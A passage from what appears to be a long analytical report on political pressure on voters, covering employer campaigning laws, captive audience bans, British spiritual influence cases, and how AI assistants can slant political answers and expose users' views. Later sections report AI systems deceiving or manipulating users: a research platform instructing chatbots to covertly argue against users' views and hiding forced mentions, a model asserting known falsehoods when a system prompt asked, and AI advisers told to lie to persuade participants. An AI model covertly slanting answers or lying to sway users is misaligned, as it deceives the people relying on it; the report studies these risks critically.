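The placard rule also has some odd gaps. It covers tickets and candidates but not ballot measures, so a poster warning that a higher minimum wage will lead to job losses is illegal only if it amounts to a threat. The rule also doesn't apply before a primary, or to speeches. If Norman Kelley told his quarrymen in a speech that half of them would lose their jobs if the Democrats won, he would have had to answer under the general ban on threats instead. An employer who breaks either rule commits a misdemeanour, and a corporation also forfeits its charter, the document that gives it legal existence.

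### Supervisors and the Hatch Act

A manager who asks an employee to help with a campaign may not need to make a threat, because the employee already knows that the manager decides on promotions. The Hatch Act, a US federal law of 1939, bars employees of the federal executive branch, apart from the president and vice president, from using their official authority or influence to affect an election. Under the rules implementing the Act, a supervisor may not ask a subordinate to volunteer for a campaign. The supervisor also may not accept such help, even if the subordinate offers it freely and does the work at the weekend.

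Federal employees also may not campaign on duty or in a government building. Since Congress loosened the Act in 1993, most have been free to campaign in their own time. Before that, the Act barred them from active campaigning even in their own time. The letter carriers' union challenged the Act on free-speech grounds, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1973. The Court accepted the view of Congress and successive presidents that banning coercion was not enough, because employees might feel tacit pressure to do political chores for their superiors.

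That reasoning fits most workplaces, but the Hatch Act does not apply to private firms, so it would not stop the manager at the insurance firm from inviting the clerk to a fundraiser. American courts give the government more freedom to manage its own staff than to regulate what private employers say.

### Meetings that workers cannot leave

In 2014, about 200 construction workers at a ConocoPhillips site in Alaska were told to attend a "safety stand-down", the kind of meeting that usually follows a serious accident. Instead, a company representative talked to them about the coming election and a ballot measure that would have repealed a tax cut for oil companies. The message was that their jobs depended on the tax cut. Some workers said afterwards that they had feared for their jobs. This account comes from *NLRB rules anti-union captive audience meetings an illegal abuse of employer power*,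 published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports laws against such meetings.

A captive audience meeting is one that workers must attend while the employer argues for its view on politics, religion or unions. State bans generally let the employer hold the meeting and invite everyone, but forbid punishing a worker who stays away. The Economic Policy Institute counted 12 states with such laws in late 2024, and Rhode Island followed. Maryland joined 13 other states when its governor signed a ban on 28 April 2026, according to the law firm Tydings in *Maryland's New "Captive Meetings" Law* (2026), which makes at least 14 states with bans. Clark, in *DE's Pending Captive Audience Meeting Ban*, reports that Delaware's legislature had also passed a ban and sent it to the governor.

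Maryland's law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, is typical of these bans. An employer may not discipline a worker for declining to listen to its political or religious opinions at a meeting, or refuse to hire an applicant for that reason. Employers may still hold voluntary meetings and give workers any information they need to do their jobs. Political organisations may still require their staff to hear about their political aims. A first violation can cost up to $10,000 and a later one up to $25,000.

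California's ban, SB 399, remains law, but the state cannot currently enforce it. The law protected workers who skipped a meeting or declined to "receive, or listen to any communications" meant to convey the employer's political or religious opinions. Workers who skipped a meeting were still paid for that time. Three business groups sued before the law came into force, and a district court suspended it while the case went on. On 29 October 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld that order. Judge Richard Tallman (2026) gave the court's reasons in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*.

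California argued that the law regulated conduct, the punishment of workers, rather than speech. The court disagreed because whether an employer had broken the law depended on what it said in the meeting. An employer could still discipline someone for skipping a meeting about forklifts, but not for skipping one about an election. The law also applied only to the employer's own opinions. For both reasons the court applied strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

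California answered that workers are a captive audience and need protection from speech they cannot avoid. The court replied that judges had used that idea only when the government was managing its own property, such as advertising space on public buses, or when a rule applied whatever the speech was about, like a limit on noise. No court had used it to justify restricting private speech on a particular subject in a private workplace.

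The court made only a preliminary ruling that the business groups would probably win, but the ruling threatens the bans in Alaska, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington, which belong to the same federal circuit. The same argument has also protected employers with very different politics. Bruenig (2026), in *10/30/2026: Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law*, lists among the cases the court cited a 2024 decision against a Florida law that targeted diversity training by restricting mandatory workplace meetings on certain topics.

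States in the Midwest have done better in court, and their bans remain in place for now, but these rulings did not decide whether the bans violate free speech. A federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to Minnesota's ban by two votes to one in September 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following February. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Won't Review Minnesota Ban on Anti-Union Meetings* (2026) explains that the case was decided on sovereign immunity, which limits when people can sue a state and its officials. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Wins Dismissal of Challenge to 'Captive Audience' Ban* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed the Illinois challenge on the same ground. When the challengers appealed, one judge said their suit rested on a "series of ifs", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Skeptical Of Bid To Block Ill. 'Captive Audience' Ban*.

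The opponents also argue that federal labour law already governs what employers may tell workers about unions and leaves no room for state rules. The California ruling did not address this argument. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, ruled in 2024 that captive audience meetings against unions were illegal. Its ruling did not cover meetings about political elections, and a later board could reverse it.

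### Spiritual influence in British elections

British law treats it as a kind of undue influence for a priest to tell a believer that he will lose his soul if he votes a certain way. *Undue Spiritual Influence* (McColgan, 2017) traces the offence through the disputed Irish elections of the nineteenth century. Nine election challenges on this ground succeeded between 1852 and 1893, all in Ireland.

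Judges tried to let the clergy take some part in politics. In a case from Longford, the court held that a priest could canvass and persuade people to vote a particular way, but could not declare it a sin to vote otherwise or refuse someone the sacraments over their vote.

The 1892 elections in County Meath went well past that limit. They followed a split among Irish nationalists over their leader, Charles Stewart Parnell. The local bishop had a letter read in churches saying that nobody could remain a Catholic while clinging to "Parnellism". He also said in a sermon that he would be more hopeful at the deathbed of a profligate than at a Parnellite's. One priest told a voter that he would refuse to attend him on his deathbed. In the southern half of the county, priests acted as polling agents at all but one of the ten polling places. At least 900 voters there could not read and had to declare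 their choice in front of the priests, so the secret ballot did not protect them. The judge added that a voter could not avoid his priest after the election as he could a layman.

Michael Davitt, who lost his seat in North Meath because of the ruling, accepted that the evidence left the judges no choice, but was certain that the clergy had not changed a single vote. He pointed out that many Catholics had voted for the Parnellites anyway. The historian J. H. Whyte later argued that priests could usually lead people only where they already wanted to go. If so, the judges may sometimes have mistaken agreement for obedience, though this is unlikely for a man who feared dying without a priest.

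The offence then went more or less unused for about 120 years, until a court in 2015 overturned the re-election of Lutfur Rahman as mayor of Tower Hamlets in east London. The election commissioner who tried the case, Richard Mawrey, found Rahman guilty of several corrupt and illegal practices, including bribery, and held his agents responsible for postal vote fraud. The finding of spiritual influence, only one part of the judgment, rested on remarks by the chairman of the local Council of Mosques and on a letter in a Bengali and English newspaper, signed by 101 imams and other religious figures. The letter praised Rahman's record on housing and education, complained of propaganda against Muslims, and strongly urged residents to support him. It also said everyone had the right to choose a candidate. Mawrey read the letter as telling Muslims they had a religious duty to vote for Rahman.

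McColgan thinks this finding was wrong. Nobody had threatened voters with hell or called a vote for another candidate a sin, which was what the Irish judges had looked for. She also thinks Mawrey too readily assumed that Muslims would do what religious leaders told them, and that the leaders' influence was harmful. He contrasted educated and politically literate people with a community that was "traditional, respectful of authority", and compared Muslims in modern London with the simple Catholic believers of nineteenth-century judgments.

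This criticism is convincing. A law meant to protect people from domination can treat them as unable to think for themselves, and a court may be most tempted to do that with a minority it does not know well. Courts should apply the same test to an appeal from an imam and an endorsement from a bishop.

McColgan rejects the journalist Giles Fraser's stronger claim that the offence began in racist hostility towards Irish Catholics. The 1854 statute was mainly about money and did not mention spiritual harm, and one of the judges who applied it most harshly was a Catholic. She thinks the Irish cases make more sense as an effort to protect the established order. In an 1874 case from Galway, a judge condemned intimidation by a mob that priests had allegedly led, but said that landlords and employers were entitled to threaten eviction or dismissal as long as they did not do so to affect the election.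 Priests often opposed the landlords' candidates, so stricter treatment of priests helped the landlords.

Parliament kept the offence when it rewrote the law in 2022. The *Representation of the People Act 1983* now lists "causing spiritual injury to, or placing undue spiritual pressure on, a person" alongside violence, financial loss and intimidation. The older wording still applies to local elections in Scotland and Wales, according to Law & Religion UK's *"Spiritual influence" and elections – an update* (2024).

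During the reform, the UK's law commissions proposed defining undue influence as "pressure, duress or trickery" and asked whether it should also cover "the abuse of a position of influence", as quoted in Law & Religion UK's *"Spiritual influence" and elections*. Parliament did not add a general rule against such abuse. A carer who persuades a trusting patient to vote for the carer's favourite candidate, without threats or tricks, commits no offence under this part of the law, though a religious leader who did the same might.

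### How often American employers campaign to their workers

Many workers in the United States have received political messages from their employers, but few receive them often. In *Turning Americans into "Employee Voters"*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez uses a 2015 telephone survey he commissioned to estimate that about one worker in four, or 29 to 39 million people, had at some point heard from a manager about voting, candidates or political issues. Many of them received only a reminder to register or vote. Other figures use looser definitions than his, or unclear ones.

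| Survey | Workers who reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hertel-Fernandez, 2015 | Messages only about registering or turning out | 11% |
| Hertel-Fernandez, 2015 | Messages about issues or candidates | 13% |
| Hertel-Fernandez, 2015 | Any political contact in the past two years | about 5% |
| National Journal, 2014 | An employer who was vocal about politics or legislation | about a third |
| BIPAC, 2000 | Hearing from the boss about politics | 7% |
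| BIPAC, 2010 | Hearing from the boss about politics | 10% |
| BIPAC, 2014 | Hearing from the boss about politics | 31% |

BIPAC is a business group that helps firms mobilise their workers, so it had a reason to report fast growth. Its 31% is also hard to reconcile with Hertel-Fernandez's 5%, even allowing for the different questions asked. All these figures are more than ten years old.

According to the Economic Policy Institute, the 2015 research found that 20% of workers whose employers had contacted them received at least one message threatening job losses, closure, or changes to wages and hours. Since one in four workers had been contacted, that is 5% of all workers. The figure probably includes honest forecasts as well as threats, because workers may not be able to tell them apart. In 2012, for example, the paper company Georgia Pacific warned its employees that they might "suffer the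 consequences" if its favoured candidates lost. Some might have read this as a comment on the economy, and others as a warning about their jobs.

Employers can also track how workers respond. In 2010 a regional president at Harrah's casinos sent supervisors in Las Vegas a spreadsheet with a row for each employee, and told them to ask whether the employee had voted and, if not, why. The home improvement chain Menard's offered its 40,000 employees an optional online civics course that argued for lower taxes and limited government. It was clear that managers would see who had taken it, and the company praised high scorers. Both companies could learn something about who was cooperating, even though they couldn't see anyone's ballot.

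It is less clear how much the messages change minds. In a 2015 survey, liberal workers who had received political messages from their employers supported about one fewer of four environmental proposals than other liberals did. Hertel-Fernandez suggests that the messages made them more conservative. They may have had some effect, but firms that lobby against environmental rules also tend to employ people whose jobs those rules could affect, and these workers might have doubted the proposals anyway. The survey cannot rule this out because the messages were not randomly assigned. Managers rated mobilising their workers as highly as hiring lobbyists, but this is better evidence of their confidence in the method than of its results.

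### Uber's messages about Proposition 22

From August 2020, Uber polled its California drivers and sent them messages in the app they used for work, urging them to vote for Proposition 22. The measure, on that November's ballot, would exempt Uber from treating its drivers as employees.

In October, less than two weeks before the election, a group of drivers brought a class action against Uber. Courthouse News' *Judge Denies Drivers' Request to Shut Down Uber's Prop 22 In-App Messages* reports that they accused the company of political coercion at work and worried that it would punish drivers who did not signal support. They relied on sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code. Section 1101 forbids employers to control or direct their employees' political activities, and section 1102 forbids them to coerce or influence employees' political action by threatening them with the loss of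 their jobs. Both sections protect employees, and Proposition 22 was about whether the drivers were employees.

The drivers asked for a temporary order that would, among other things, make Uber tell them they were free to vote for or against the measure, or not at all. Uber replied that the order would force it to speak and would silence political speech on an important public issue. Judge Richard Ulmer denied the request the following Wednesday.

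One of the judge's reasons was that the messages had begun in August and the drivers had not explained why they waited months to sue. He also found the proposed order "particularly repugnant to free speech rights", because it would have made Uber spread the drivers' own campaign messages. He called it a classic prior restraint, meaning an order that restricts speech in advance instead of penalising it afterwards. The drivers feared what Uber might do, but had not proved that it had punished anyone.

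That fear had some basis, because an answer to a poll in a work app can be linked to the driver's account, whereas ignoring a poster leaves no record. The drivers' lawyer, David Lowe, said that Uber stopped the polling the day after they sued, and that an executive promised under oath not to retaliate against anyone who opposed the measure or failed to support it. Lowe considered both to be main goals of the suit. But without a court order, Uber did not have to tell every driver who had seen the messages about the promise.

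The decision was about emergency relief and did not settle whether the messages broke the Labor Code. The drivers went on seeking penalties for the alleged violations. Voters approved Proposition 22 a few days after the decision.

### Where advocacy becomes pressure

Most of these laws let an employer argue for a candidate as long as workers lose nothing by disagreeing. The retaliation statutes protect workers who vote or speak differently, and the captive audience laws protect those who refuse to listen. *Supreme Court declines to take up challenge to Minnesota's ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, argues that the state's law leaves employers free to speak and only stops them from punishing people for "choosing not to listen". New York's placard rule and the Hatch Act are stricter, since they can forbid a message or a request even when it carries no penalty.

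The appeals court's answer to California shows a weakness in the distinction between punishing and speaking. Employers may generally require workers to attend meetings, so a state that makes an exception for politics has to judge what the employer said. But the drawback of the court's approach is that an employer that can dismiss a worker for walking out of a political speech is using its power over her wages to get her attention, which a stranger with the same opinions could not do. New York's placard rule could be open to the same free-speech objection, because it applies to one kind of speaker and one kind of message.

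Even the laws against retaliation divide people who care about free speech. Volokh argues that the risk of losing a job deters people from speaking far more than the risk of being thrown out of a shopping mall for handing out leaflets, because a new job may be hard to find and the worker may fall behind on the rent in the meantime. He also thinks punishing speech harms democracy almost as much as punishing votes, because voting means little if people are afraid to discuss the candidates first. Yet he is unsure whether the laws are a good idea. An employer may have good reason to dismiss someone whose public statements drive away customers or set colleagues against each other. Employers might also hesitate to dismiss a bad worker who could blame politics, as the Reverend John Davies did when he lost his Welsh farm.

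The Sanford Mills case is still the hardest. A rule like New York's may stop an employer from posting an honest forecast of job losses in the last ninety days of a campaign, when it would be most useful to workers. Without such a rule, an employer is free to bluff about them. A court can ask whether he meant his notice as a threat, but it may affect the workers the same way whether he did or not.

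## Who decides what the system says about politics, and who can read what users tell it

Several organisations shape an AI system's answer before the user reads it, which can make it hard to tell who is responsible for what it says. Some of the same organisations also receive what the user writes and can keep a copy.

### Five places where a slant can enter

Suppose the insurance clerk asks her office assistant about the minimum wage, and the answer leans against raising it.

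| Possible origin of the slant | Who controls it | Could the clerk notice? | Could an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The provider | Hardly ever from one answer | Yes, by collecting many answers |
| The provider's standing instructions | The provider | Only if the slant is crude | Yes, by testing, or by reading any instructions the provider publishes |
| The deployer's system prompt | Her employer | Only if the slant is crude | Rarely, without access to the firm's version |
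| Sources found by web search | Whoever runs the search, and whoever writes the pages | Partly, if the answer names its sources | Yes, by checking the sources |
| Her stored profile | The provider or her employer, and the clerk herself without meaning to | Only by comparing answers with a colleague | Only with test accounts |

Providers use training to shape how a model responds to political topics. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes rewarding Claude for replies that reflect chosen traits, such as treating opposing views with equal depth. A provider could use the same technique to reward a slant. Some slants are accidental, and Anthropic has conceded that no provider's model is fully balanced in every reply.

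Researchers can find a slant that no single user would see. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared the roughly 148,000 resulting texts with the parties' positions. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers, 2026) reports that the models favoured no single party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok was the exception and deviated markedly on migration, crime and gender.

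The middle is also a political position, and a voter for a party at either edge could fairly complain about it. The Swedish result may not hold elsewhere. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) describes an analysis of a similar set of chatbots that found large differences in how they handled political questions, with clearer partisan slants in some.

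A provider can change a model's standing instructions much faster than it can retrain the model, and one edit can alter the answers that millions of people get. Anthropic, for example, instructs Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to make each side's case as its own supporters would (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*).

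### Grok and "white genocide"

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One came from a baseball podcast that wanted statistics on the shortstop Gunnar Henderson, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had got round its review process and promised more checks on employees, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. Outsiders had only xAI's word that nobody senior had approved it. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The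 Decoder (2025), which adds that xAI afterwards posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

People noticed quickly because the subject had nothing to do with their questions and Grok replied publicly on X, where anyone could compare its answers. The clerk's assistant answers her in private. If her employer told it to criticise the minimum wage only when someone asked about wages, she would have much less reason to be suspicious.

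Even the person who writes an instruction may not foresee its effects. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI again removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). People are therefore more likely to notice a clumsy slant, but a company could also introduce one by accident.

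### What a deployer can add

Publishing the provider's instructions does not help the clerk if her employer has added its own. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how much a deployer can do without retraining a model. They built a chatbot platform on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For one group of users, they told the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

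The researchers also tried to hide this. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each mention of basic income seemed natural or forced. If a forced one came in the last paragraph of a reply, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. When the subject still came up too rarely, the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. A firm with a few competent programmers could copy most of this, although the small effect on attitudes suggests it might not change users' views much.

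A provider can train its model to refuse some instructions from deployers, but the results vary from model to model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model complied more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt asked it to assert something it knew to be false, provided it judged the harm to be low. Even strict honesty would not solve the problem, because an employer could ask the model to present only the true facts that count against a higher minimum wage.

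### Sources and stored profiles

Chatbots now look up much of what they say about elections. In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. Searching keeps answers current, but it gives some influence to whoever writes the pages they find.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard found that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A reader would see the publication's name without learning who was behind it. NewsGuard sells labels that address this problem, so it has an interest in finding it. An answer can also take an accurate fact from a partisan site, so the 48.2% is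 the share of answers that cited such sites, not the share that were slanted.

The stored profile is the least visible of the five. ChatGPT can remember facts about a user and follow saved preferences, called custom instructions. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used these features to give ChatGPT remarks by invented people without stating their politics. Its answers matched the views it had inferred, and its reasoning and vocabulary on the same subject differed from person to person. Without anyone intending it, a user who complains about taxes in March may get a different account of a tax measure in October, and will probably find it sensible.

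### How providers measure political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test using paired prompts, which make the same request from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay arguing that a higher minimum wage helps poor families, and the other for an essay arguing that it hurts them. A model does badly if it writes a full essay for one side and a single sentence for the other.

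The test now has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A Claude model grades whether the two replies show comparable depth and quality. It also checks whether each reply acknowledges other viewpoints and whether the model refused to answer. Anthropic has published the prompts and the method, so others can run the test.

| When Anthropic published the score | Model | Even-handedness |
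|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, without a system prompt | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

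The October figure comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website. OpenAI also tests its models for political bias, but its statement on the 2026 elections gives no score.

If the score is the share of pairs passed, Mythos 5.1 failed about 23 of the 1,350 pairs. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 94.9%, which would mean about 69 failures. Anthropic says the improvement came on requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. The company occasionally updates the test, so a difference of a point or two between models published months apart means little.

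A high score means that a model helps both sides about equally when they ask for the same thing, but it does not measure which way the model leans on open questions. Grok 4 scored 96% in 2025, yet Grok was the only model that stood out in the Swedish study a year later. The two results involved different countries and probably different versions of Grok, but they would be compatible even without those differences. A model could write equally good essays for and against immigration on request and still lean one way when asked to analyse it.

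The choice of grader also affects the results. Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and its grades differed most from the Claude grader's on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies even when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked. The Claude grader was stricter about this. The two graders applied different standards of even-handedness, and more testing will not settle which is right.

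Graders from other companies broadly support the recent Claude scores. When The Stochastic Parrot ran 36 pairs of its own, a Qwen model passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while a Gemini model passed each on 35. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as low as 82%. In the same tests, GPT-6 Luna declined to write an email involving a Republican neighbour seven times out of ten, but declined the Democratic version only once.

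Stray (2025) proposes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that people judge the answers. He defines an answer as neutral when as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their view, and the same percentage of each side approves. An answer that satisfies 75% of both sides would be more neutral than one that satisfies 95% of one and 60% of the other. This comes closer to what users care about, but it would cost far more than automated grading, and someone would have to decide what the sides are.

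None of these scores covers the clerk's assistant. Anthropic tests its models with no system prompt and with its consumer app's prompt, but her employer's prompt is private. Paired prompts are also single requests, whereas she may talk to the assistant all day. In safety tests on other subjects, Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Political balance might weaken in the same way, and a test of single replies would not detect it.

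### What ordinary writing gives away

An employer may be able to guess a worker's politics even if she never mentions them. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify people as Republicans or Democrats from their writing on other subjects. It used arguments by 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party, and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users who were well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

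The researchers scored the guesses with a measure called F1, which falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

| What GPT-4o read | Reddit | Debate.org |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| A user's non-political texts, using only the most confident guesses | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| A user's political texts, using only the most confident guesses | 0.83 | 0.75 |

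A single text revealed little about a user's politics, but many texts together revealed a good deal. On Reddit, a user's comments on other subjects were nearly as revealing as their comments on politics. Comments on religion, economics and health were among the more informative, while those on sport, music and films were among the less informative. Some clues were cultural references that have become political, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla. The results held up when the researchers filtered out more text that might have been political.

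GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better. But popular members of partisan forums are probably easier to classify than most people, and the study left out anyone who belonged to neither party. Its subjects were also arguing and chatting in public. A clerk who asks an assistant to tidy a spreadsheet reveals much less than someone arguing about religion, though she might reveal as much by using the assistant every day for a year.

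### Who can read the conversations

Each message the clerk types goes through her employer's software to the provider's model, and either organisation can keep a copy unless a contract, a setting or the law prevents it. Business versions of chatbots commonly let a customer's administrators search or export conversations, and many school products show pupils' chats to teachers. Companion apps usually involve no employer or teacher, but the company holds a more intimate record because remembering earlier conversations is part of what it sells.

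A tool can search these records, so nobody has to read them one by one. In its autumn sample, Anthropic could pick out the rare requests for a voting recommendation and also breaches of its election rules, which appeared in about one conversation in 50,000. Anthropic published only totals, but an employer with the same kind of tool and a list of account names could use it to find out which clerks had criticised the firm's position on the minimum wage.

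Velez and colleagues also show how a deployer can use conversations to refine a hidden slant. Before the main experiment, they replayed exchanges from participants' real conversations to see how often their prompt would make the chatbot bring up basic income. They also asked people who already used AI to bring a summary written by their usual chatbot, so that the new platform could import their preferences. A profile built with one company can therefore move to another in a single document.

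### Comparing a log with an open ballot

At Almaden in 1886, the mine's cashier could see the colour of each man's ticket as he voted. A log of a worker's conversations with an AI system contains her questions and opinions, often from weeks before the election, and she can still change her mind or vote differently in secret.

The worker in the earlier example would lose $200 if his employer punished him. Suppose the employer guesses workers' politics from chat logs, is right 80% of the time, and punishes everyone it believes to be on the other side. A worker who is on the other side then has an expected loss of $160. Voting the employer's way would not reduce it, because the guess depends on what he typed. If he could write like a supporter of the employer's side, his chance of punishment would fall to 20% and his expected loss would fall by $120, to $40.

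So a log makes opinions easier to punish, because it records them far more fully than the workplace talk that employers relied on after the secret ballot, though it does not restore the old control over votes. The threat would also be inaccurate, because with 500 clerks and the same error rate, the firm would misjudge about 100 of them, including some who agreed with it. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that avoiding politics might not be enough to hide a worker's views.

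The comparison becomes closer when people show a chatbot their ballot, as voters across the country did in 2026, according to Free Systems. On an employer's system, a conversation that ended with a choice in every race would resemble the cashier's list. It would not prove how the clerk voted, since she could tell the assistant one thing and mark another, but her employer might still act on it.

It is unclear how much people hold back when they know a chatbot keeps a record. The voters who photographed their ballots evidently were not too worried, and even Rikki Powers held back only his final choices. These are anecdotes about people using consumer apps, with no employer involved. The clerk has more to lose. She may stop asking about the ballot measure if she assumes that her manager can read her questions, whether or not he does.

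## Why people defer to an adviser they have come to rely on

If the clerk asks her assistant about the minimum wage, she has to decide how much weight to give its answer. British tenants faced a similar choice when a landlord offered an opinion, but no one could tell from election results which tenants trusted his judgment and which feared him. Experiments can isolate trust because the adviser in them cannot punish anyone.

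### Measuring how far advice moves someone

Psychologists usually study advice with a judge and an adviser. The judge makes an estimate, hears the adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the judge's movement as a share of the gap between the two estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that 40 of 100 senators voted for a bill. The adviser says 80, and the judge settles on 70. She has moved 30 of the 40 votes between her guess and the adviser's, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. When judge and adviser are equally well informed and make unrelated errors, the midpoint of their estimates works best on average. A weight of 0.75 makes sense only if she has reason to think the adviser knows more than she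 does.

The measure misses the effect of advice that matches the judge's first answer, because the gap between the two is then zero, although such advice may make her more confident. It also doesn't record why she changed her answer. She may have trusted the adviser or been given a good reason, and only the first is deference.

A voter choosing between two candidates can't partly follow an adviser's recommendation. In experiments with only two possible answers, researchers count how often judges switch to the adviser's answer.

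### Taking advice from a model that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. Participants got about half the answers right, no better than guessing.

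Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most cases the adviser was an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong.

Over the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the researchers could measure how much its record influenced people. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer to the final question.

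| Experiment and adviser | Participant's view before the final conversation | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
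| 4, AI | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Participants relied less on an adviser with a bad record if they learned the correct answers, but without that feedback its record made no detectable difference. The third experiment is the most convincing because it assigned feedback at random and used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still talked 48% of people out of that answer, compared with 38% for a model with a perfect record, a difference that chance could explain.

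Feedback showing that the model had been right also made people easier to mislead when it was later wrong. In the third experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer in the final conversation, whatever its earlier record. Among people who had just seen it proved right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had reasonably learned that the model was reliable.

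### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that trust in the model began high and fell only when people saw evidence of error. They had expected people to be wary at first and to defer more as the model proved itself. In the fourth experiment, the AI adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. The figure was 90% after four correct answers, but chance could explain the rise. One exploratory comparison found a clearer gain from a good record, so experience may have some effect. In the first experiment, the success rate of the model that was right half the time fell from 77% to 54% over four conversations as people saw its errors.

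In the first conversation, human advisers persuaded only half of the people who disagreed with them. These advisers were other participants, who had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they understood it. The AI's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. The AI's greater success therefore reflects better arguments, or at least better-sounding ones, as well as any special trust in machines.

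One part of the third experiment comes closer to measuring deference alone. Some participants saw only a single line from "the LLM Assistant" naming the answer it said was correct, with no reasons or conversation. Among those who received no feedback, 16% to 19% switched to that answer from a correct one they had been almost sure of, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Conversation more than doubled the rate, which suggests that much of the model's influence there came from what it said.

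People sometimes noticed that the model was wrong without trusting it any less. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers they had initially disagreed with but only 48% of the false ones, so many evidently found the false arguments weak. But on the final question, they were as willing to follow a model that had argued for four false answers as one that had argued for four true ones. In the first experiment, participants who got feedback rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% still took its advice on the final question. About 40% would have switched by chance, because they had been unsure of their answer.

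Participants also could not tell why the model was wrong. They thought it was about equally likely that its errors were unintentional and that someone had told it to mislead them. If the insurance clerk noticed a slanted answer from her assistant, she might likewise assume it was an ordinary error and not suspect her employer's system prompt.

People who said they knew more physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first but were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat more resistant to persuasion.

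### Why politics seldom corrects an adviser

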